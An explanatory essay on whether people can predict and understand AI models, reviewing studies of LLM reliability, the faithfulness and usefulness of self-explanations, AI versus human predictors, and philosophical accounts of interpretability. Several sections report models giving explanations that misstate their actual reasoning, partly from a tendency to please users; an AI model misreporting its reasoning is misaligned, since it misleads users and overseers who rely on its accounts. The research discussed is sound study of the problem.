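People might expect a model to get easy questions right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about geography and science, and reformatted text. The researchers used a study of human participants to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, for example, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

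Models were less accurate on questions that people judged harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped predict errors. But users still needed to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. No LLaMA model got even 60 per cent right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

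Zhou and colleagues point out that a weak model can be more predictable than a strong one. Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to trust them with arithmetic. People would therefore be surprised if one of these models failed at "Add 3913 and 92", especially if it correctly answered "3913 + 92 =".

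Later models' limits were also harder to notice, because they tended to give wrong answers that sounded sensible, where early models often avoided the question. In a second study, people who checked models' answers frequently overlooked mistakes on difficult questions. Schellaert, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, concludes that having users supervise the models is not the solution.

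In a note accompanying the paper, Zhou and colleagues describe dozens of similar failures in models from later in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and selected failures can't show how often a model fails. The examples also don't cover the models of 2025 and 2026, which may make far fewer mistakes on easy questions.

### Asking the model to explain itself

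A language model can write its own explanation, unlike the price models and image classifiers in earlier experiments. It can reason step by step before answering (a "chain of thought") or justify its answer afterwards. Users can get either kind just by asking.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied greatly between models and datasets, and concluded that users can't generally trust self-explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that self-explanations come from genuine introspection and warns that a model may produce a coherent but misleading account, partly because of its tendency to please the user.

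However, even an unfaithful explanation might help someone predict a model's next answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with counterfactual simulation. In one example, a user asks GPT-4, "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answers yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that pork is uncommon in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, for religious reasons.

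The altered question is "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" Anyone who accepted the explanation would expect another yes, because pork belly is pork, but GPT-4 answers no. The explanation is factually correct, but it gives the reader a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had language models write ten altered questions for each explanation. Mechanical Turk workers then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied to each question. An explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. The researchers repeated this with GPT-4 in place of the workers for a second task, in which a model picks the better of two replies to an online post.

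| Task | Who predicted | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, reasoning first | GPT-4, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no factual questions | People | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Better of two replies | GPT-4 | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

When people thought they could predict the model's next answer from its explanation, they were wrong about one time in five. Having the model reason before answering gave no clear advantage. The explanations also allowed predictions for only about 59 per cent of the altered questions.

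These workers were not typical lay users, because they had to get at least nine of eleven practice questions right and could ask the researchers for help. They were told to follow the explanation wherever it applied, so someone who suspected that GPT-4 would contradict itself could not say so. Chen and colleagues also didn't test how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. Some of the 80 per cent must come from common knowledge, since GPT-4 and a sensible person will often give the same answer to a factual question.

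People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* made the missing comparison in January 2026, using a before-and-after design like Hase and Bansal's. Twenty-eight volunteers saw yes-or-no questions with answers from a "robot", which was GPT-4. They predicted its answer to a follow-up question, then predicted again after reading its explanation. The researchers used 50 original questions and wrote follow-ups in seven ways.

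| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Original with an assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Original with supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Original with a key term replaced by a similar one | 76% | 80% |
| Original with a quantity word changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
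| **All types** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

With explanations, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a gain of two percentage points. A gain this small could be due to chance or to seeing the same item a second time. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People who become much more confident but only slightly more accurate may end up worse off, because they will check fewer answers.

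The gains were also largest on follow-up questions that added a fact or swapped in a similar term. These changes often leave the right answer unchanged, so a person can do well without an explanation by repeating GPT-4's first answer. On the follow-ups that language models wrote, people were right 53 per cent of the time with or without the explanation, barely better than chance. They did worse than chance when the follow-up reversed an assumption.

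Participants also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they included a rule that applied to the follow-up. One participant read that certain programmes give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that GPT-4 would say few pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. But a persuasive detail could lead people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant read a comparison between postal workers and people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

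GPT-4 dates from 2023, and this study doesn't show whether people would gain more from the explanations of a newer model.

### Explanations from newer models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five AI models, including some of the 18, made the predictions, so none of the results below come from people.

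Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease, and explained its answer. The predictors then had to say how the model would answer for a similar case. Mayne and colleagues took most of the similar cases from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure, whereas earlier researchers had often altered the original text by inserting random words or having a language model edit it. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics.

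Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. A score of zero means the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means they misled the predictors.

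Explanations from each of the 18 models improved prediction accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gave NSG scores between 11 and 37 per cent. Larger models explained themselves better within some families, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Scores varied more by subject, with an average NSG of 42.8 per cent for diabetes cases but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

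In one of those dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, and the explanation it gave was a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. Contrary to that explanation, it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 15 per cent for the smallest model.

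Models are hard to predict partly because they don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers calculated that even a perfect predictor, who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question, could reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. The model's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for some but not most of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain information about that model that another model could not supply. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more helpful for every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of what helped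 the predictors was a plausible account of why anyone might give that answer.

### Reasoning compared with highlighted evidence

Feature attributions, like self-explanations, can be put into words. Hong and Roth (2026), who also ran the January study, compared the two in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Feature attributions come from software that, much like LIME, alters parts of the input and records how the output changes. A fixed template turned the results into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the relevant text.

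Three small open models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The test used 1,204 question pairs and no human participants. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

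| Explanation | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent writing didn't make an explanation useful. GPT-4o mini's smoother version of the attributions helped much less than the stiff template that included a whole sentence. Single words barely helped, probably because they lacked context.

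Step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin, although neither Chen and colleagues nor the January study found a clear advantage for it. The difference may come from the task, since both questions in each pair were about the same passage. In one case, the model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would not answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, which a careful reader could have predicted from the passage alone.

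Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers, to check whether the reasoning helped by giving information about the passage rather than about the model. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points to GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama 3's answers and an average of 18.2 points to its predictions of the other models' answers. This suggests that about three-quarters of the gain came from information about the passage, and only the remaining quarter from anything specific to Llama 3.

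### Why AI predictors are weak evidence about people

Researchers use AI predictors because human studies are slow and expensive. Testing 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases would take an enormous number of human participants. There is also some evidence that AI models can stand in for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human workers on the factual questions about as much as the workers agreed with one another (0.49 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But those workers were judging what a text implied, which tests reading comprehension as much as prediction.

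The January study is a better check because both people and AI judges predicted a model's answers. The explanations improved the weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the averages for the AI judges also cover explanations from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. The AI judges could also decline to infer an answer, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. But on the items that people had judged, the AI judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

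*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) shows how an AI predictor can score well without using an explanation. The researchers asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies people's occupations from their biographies. They split the test cases evenly between the classifier's successes and failures, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent.

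The AI predictors were given a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples of the classifier's behaviour. They still scored above 70 per cent on several datasets. With a classifier that is right half the time, even a predictor that matched all the correct answers would have to match 40 per cent of the mistakes to score 70 per cent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The predictors may have been confused by the same cases as the classifier, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. A lay user who knew the right answers would not have this advantage.

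Explanations made little difference to these predictions. For one set of occupations, a poor explanation method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a good one used words like "Dentistry" and "teeth". The AI predictors scored 71.2 per cent with both. Explanations helped most clearly with a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors were less able to answer from their own knowledge. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

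Hiding the class names, as the earlier ConSim experiments had done, created a different problem. The researchers made up an explanation that only named the predicted class, so that "Class_0" came with the label "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every real method because it revealed what placeholders like "Class_0" stood for.

The paper used four fairly small AI predictors and tested text classifiers instead of chatbots explaining themselves, so its results don't overturn those of Mayne and colleagues, who compared the same predictors with and without explanations and found a consistent gain. The results show that a predictor's score can depend heavily on what it already knows, and lay users know different things. A person may need an explanation to learn which symptoms suggest heart disease, for example, or may have trouble applying the explanation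 to a new patient. The size and even the direction of the difference could vary by task.

Hong and Roth leave open how closely such AI predictions match human thinking. Researchers could test this by giving lay users a sample of Mayne and colleagues' cases, with the same explanations from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and comparing the users' gains with those of the AI predictors.

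## Whether predicting a model amounts to understanding it

Lay users predicted several of GPT-4o's feed rankings without knowing how GPT-4o works, and other groups learned from examples how a neural network tends to behave. The main objection to calling this understanding is that a person can predict a model well without knowing anything specific to that model.

### Giving one's own answer

In a hypothetical example, a newspaper uses a classifier to remove abusive comments from its website. A reader decides which of 100 comments are abusive, and the classifier makes the same decision on 95 of them. Of the other five, it removes four that the reader considers harmless, all written in a regional dialect, and leaves up one that the reader considers abusive. If the reader predicts that the classifier will always agree with them, they score 95 per cent but miss all five disagreements.

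Those five cases may be the ones that matter, because four people have lost harmless comments and someone else has to put up with abuse. The reader would have made the same 100 predictions about any other classifier, because the strategy uses no information about this one. The score measures how often the reader and the classifier agree, and the reader could get that score without seeing any of the classifier's outputs.

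Someone who knows more about the classifier can score lower. Suppose a second reader makes the same judgments about the comments but has noticed that the classifier has trouble with dialect. This reader predicts that the classifier will remove all 14 harmless comments in dialect, but it removes only four, so ten of those predictions are wrong.

| How the reader predicts | Correct predictions | Disagreements foreseen |
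|---|---|---|
| Always gives their own answer | 95 of 100 | 0 of 5 |
| Expects every comment in dialect to disappear | 89 of 100 | 4 of 5 |
| Knows exactly when the classifier will disagree | 100 of 100 | 5 of 5 |

Measuring accuracy on ordinary cases can give a lower score to people who know where a model goes wrong. A reader who predicts d disagreements and is right about h of them scores 95 − d + 2h, so predicting a disagreement raises the score only if the prediction is right more than half the time. Because there are 19 agreements for every disagreement, a warning sign has to be more than 19 times as common among the disagreements as among the agreements to raise the score. Dialect is only about eight times as common. A reader who relies on it predicts 14 disagreements and identifies four of the five real ones, which lowers the score from 95 to 95 − 14 + 8, or 89.

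A person can predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on a different feature from the one the model uses. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, mentions a tank classifier that relies on the time of day. If all the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and all those without tanks in the afternoon, a person who looked for tanks would predict every output correctly. The same person would predict the wrong output for a tank photographed in the afternoon.

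The objection is strong against the comparison of student and house models, in which participants already knew the field, but weak against the experiment with a network that answered questions about photographs, because people often had no answer of their own.

The feed experiment falls in between. Popowski and colleagues didn't tell participants what the algorithm was looking for, so participants had to work out the question before they could give their own answer. Someone who discovered that a feed put well-written posts first had learned a fact about that feed. From then on, they could rely on their own view of good writing without learning where GPT-4o's view differed. Popowski and colleagues claim only that their three criteria produce "predictive understanding", a fair description of this kind of knowledge.

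### Understanding for a purpose

The usual reply to the objection is that understanding is relative to a purpose. People can predict how a dropped cup will fall without understanding general relativity, and most of them have no use for the theory. Popowski and colleagues describe a vending machine in which a button sends a signal that turns a metal spiral, which pushes a bag of crisps forward until it falls. To buy crisps, customers can ignore the mechanism and remember only that the item they choose appears in the opening after they pay.

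Grote takes a similar view of medical models in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or to help clinicians make good decisions with machines. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether someone understands a model without saying what they need to do with it.

The reply seems to imply, awkwardly, that the newspaper reader understands the classifier for the purpose of guessing its outputs, even though the reader has never seen one. One way to avoid this is to require that a person's predictions depend on the model. A vending machine customer meets this requirement, because they will press a different button if they learn that two have been swapped. A reader who always gives their own answer will make the same predictions even if the newspaper installs a different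 classifier. They may still be right most of the time, but it is hard to say that they understand either classifier.

How much a person needs to know about a system depends on their purpose, which may be to use it, contest one of its decisions or find its errors.

#### Using a system

An ordinary reader of the comments page needs to know very little about the classifier. If it usually agrees with them and its mistakes are a minor annoyance, they can use their own judgment to predict what it will do.

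An editor who is responsible for the page has more at stake. Suppose the editor takes one minute to check a decision and always catches a mistake when checking, and each uncaught mistake takes m minutes of handling complaints. If all five disagreements are the classifier's mistakes, the total time spent on 100 comments is as follows.

| What the editor checks | Cost in minutes | If m = 2 | If m = 30 |
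|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5m | 10 | 150 |
| Everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the 14 harmless comments in dialect | 14 + m | 16 | 44 |

The editor does best to leave the classifier alone when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes are serious, knowing that it has trouble with dialect saves more than half the work, even though acting on that knowledge would lower the editor's score in a prediction experiment. The editor doesn't need to know anything about the classifier's parameters, because a rough idea of where it fails is enough. People can sometimes learn this from examples.

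#### Contesting a decision

People rarely contest decisions they agree with. If applicants agree with a bank's model in 95 per cent of cases, most appeals will come from the other 5 per cent, where the own-answer strategy has already failed. Telling the bank "I would have approved me" gives it no reason to change the decision. To contest it, an applicant needs to know which facts the model used, in case one is wrong, and which changes would have led to a different result.

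European Union law gives people a right to this kind of information. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The credit assessment firm had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed implied that her credit was very good. The court held that people subject to such automated decisions can require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Firms must explain even complex procedures, and neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile like this one, the court said, a national court could accept information about how much the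 result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Under the ruling, firms may use complex models, but they can't satisfy the law by publishing a formula that customers can't follow. The court suggested telling applicants what would have happened if their data had been different, which is close to counterfactual simulation. It didn't say how firms should check that applicants understand the explanation. This matters because the British participants who read explanations of disease-risk models often drew unsupported conclusions from counterfactual statements. An applicant told that another £5,000 of income would have secured the loan may wrongly assume that the same increase would be enough next year, after their debts have changed.

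#### Finding errors

Popowski and colleagues concede that finding errors often requires knowing a system's internals, because users need to know what an algorithm is doing when it fails to achieve its aim. This is their most important limit on the claim that people can understand complex algorithms, though how much they concede depends on what counts as "finding" an error.

A customer can see that a vending machine has failed when no crisps appear, without knowing about the spiral, because they know what should have happened. Similarly, the newspaper reader can spot all five disagreements by comparing their own answers with the classifier's outputs, even though they predicted none of the five when they used those answers as a guide. But this works only if the person's judgment is at least as good as the model's, which it won't be for a 50-digit sum. The person also has to use that judgment,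 and users of the clear apartment-price model largely failed to do so when it overpriced a small apartment with three bathrooms.

Anticipating errors is harder, because the person has to know what the errors have in common. Outsiders can sometimes work this out, as people did when they learned which objects an assembly-line assistant misjudged. They can't if the errors have no visible pattern, or if the conditions that cause them haven't occurred. Someone who had seen only the tank classifier's outputs for photos of tanks taken in the morning and empty fields taken in the afternoon couldn't tell what it was responding to.

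Tracing an error to its cause usually requires examining the system's internals. A technician who wants to know why crisps got stuck in a vending machine has to look at the spiral. For neural networks, this is the work of mechanistic interpretation, which *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes as explaining how a model's mathematical operations learn and express a solution. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that society needs such work for safety, because methods that explain a system piece by piece don't show how it works as a whole. Lay users can't be expected to do this work, so they depend on specialists for it, as they do with cars and medicines.

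### Whether complexity prevents explanation

Philosophers have asked more generally whether complexity is the real obstacle to understanding. In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that complexity does not prevent explanation. They show that four established accounts of scientific explanation each apply to neural networks as they would to anything else that scientists study.

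On a causal account of explanation, scientists explain an event by tracing the process that produced it. The calculations that turn a photograph into the output "cat" are such a process, so a full record of them would explain the output even if it ran to ten million lines and nobody could take it in. Erasmus and colleagues therefore distinguish being explainable from being understandable. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

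The same distinction gives the strongest reason to doubt that this helps lay users. The argument for simplicity is about what people can understand, and a ten-million-line explanation does not change its conclusion. The hard part is the interpretation, which must shorten the explanation without losing what the user needs. Erasmus and colleagues do show that "this network is too complex to explain" is a poor excuse. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about a firm's duty to explain, but it also required an explanation that people can follow.

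### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Sullivan asks whether scientists can learn about the world from a model they don't fully understand. She separates understanding a model from using it to understand something else, and illustrates the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board ends up segregated.

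Schelling's segregation model can run on a checkerboard or a computer, in any programming language, and people can learn from it without following any particular coin. But on its own, it shows only how segregation could arise from individual preferences. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers need evidence that such preferences influence where people move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than complexity or opacity does.

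Sullivan applies the argument to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. In tests on 78 conditions, it made more accurate predictions than earlier models. Sullivan says it shows how a single model can predict many diseases from past records, but doesn't explain why a particular patient develops schizophrenia. In her view, inspecting the weights would not explain this either, because researchers would still lack evidence that the patterns the model uses reflect real features of the disease.

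This argument gives lay users only limited support. A refused applicant wants to understand the bank's model, and Sullivan accepts that hidden workings can prevent that. She also accepts that people who know only a model's inputs and outputs, as is usual with a black box, understand it very little. But she allows for an exception that fits the feed experiment well. Someone who already knows what factorials are (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, for instance) can understand a sealed box that computes them without seeing its workings, while someone who has never heard of factorials would understand little. People who recognise that a feed ranks posts by writing quality are in a similar position, although people agree less about writing quality than about factorials.

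In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) notes that he and a colleague have challenged Sullivan's position. How much a scientist must know about a model depends largely on how strictly one defines understanding. If understanding a disease means being able to explain it, the scientist has to know which patterns the model relies on before gathering evidence about whether those patterns are real. Reducing link uncertainty would then require at least a partial look inside the model. Sullivan thinks indirect methods, such as maps of the most influential parts of an image, can supply enough of this high-level information. That seems optimistic, given how little such maps helped people tell two kinds of fox apart.

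Sullivan has also qualified her position in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, where she argues that a model needs to be more transparent when the inductive risk (the risk of harm from accepting a wrong conclusion) is greater. This brings her closer to Rudin, who argues for using simple models in high-stakes decisions.

### What makes simple models understandable

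Räz asks why people find simple models easy to understand. He focuses on what he calls functional interpretability, which means understanding what a model does across all its inputs, not how it does it or why its outputs match the world. He argues that this is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model. Nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does without first knowing what it does, and people can't challenge a prediction unless they know what it is.

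Räz holds that a person has to grasp a model to understand it, not just feel that they understand it. They might do so, for example, by working out how changing an input would change the output, or by anticipating the model's general behaviour without doing the calculation. He then examines how people can do this with two standard kinds of simple model.

In a linear model, the same change to an input always has the same effect. Once someone learns that an extra bathroom adds $350,000 to one apartment's predicted price, they know it adds $350,000 to every other apartment's. A decision tree instead divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one output for each, so knowing its output for 19-year-olds may reveal nothing about its output for 40-year-olds. A reader has to start with the whole tree and work down.

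Räz looks for a mathematical property that would explain why both are understandable, and finds none. Linear models change smoothly and trees jump. The only models that belong to both families are those that give the same output for every input, which are perfectly understandable and nearly useless. He concludes that people understand simple models in at least two ways, and that four things make a model harder to grasp:

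- more input features
- a larger model, such as a tree with more branches
- more complicated curves in the effect of a single feature
- more complicated interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on others.

A small decision tree can contain complicated interactions and still be easy to read, because each interaction is only a series of yes-or-no questions. Räz therefore doubts that anyone can give every model a single interpretability score. But he rejects the conclusion, which he associates with Lipton, that interpretability is ill-defined. He points out that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether a given proof is acceptable.

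Neural networks score poorly on all four of Räz's factors, so he gives them a low degree of interpretability. The feed experiment is the best evidence against this, because many participants could anticipate GPT-4o's ranking of posts without calculating anything, which is one of Räz's tests of whether a person grasps a model. His factors describe a model in terms of its raw inputs, such as the words in a post, but for a person who thinks in terms of good and bad writing, the ranking depends on a single feature.

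Räz could answer that these participants grasped only part of what the model does, because functional interpretability concerns a model's behaviour as a whole and the participants compared only posts from opposite ends of the ranking. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, so he could still accept that they partly understood the ranking.
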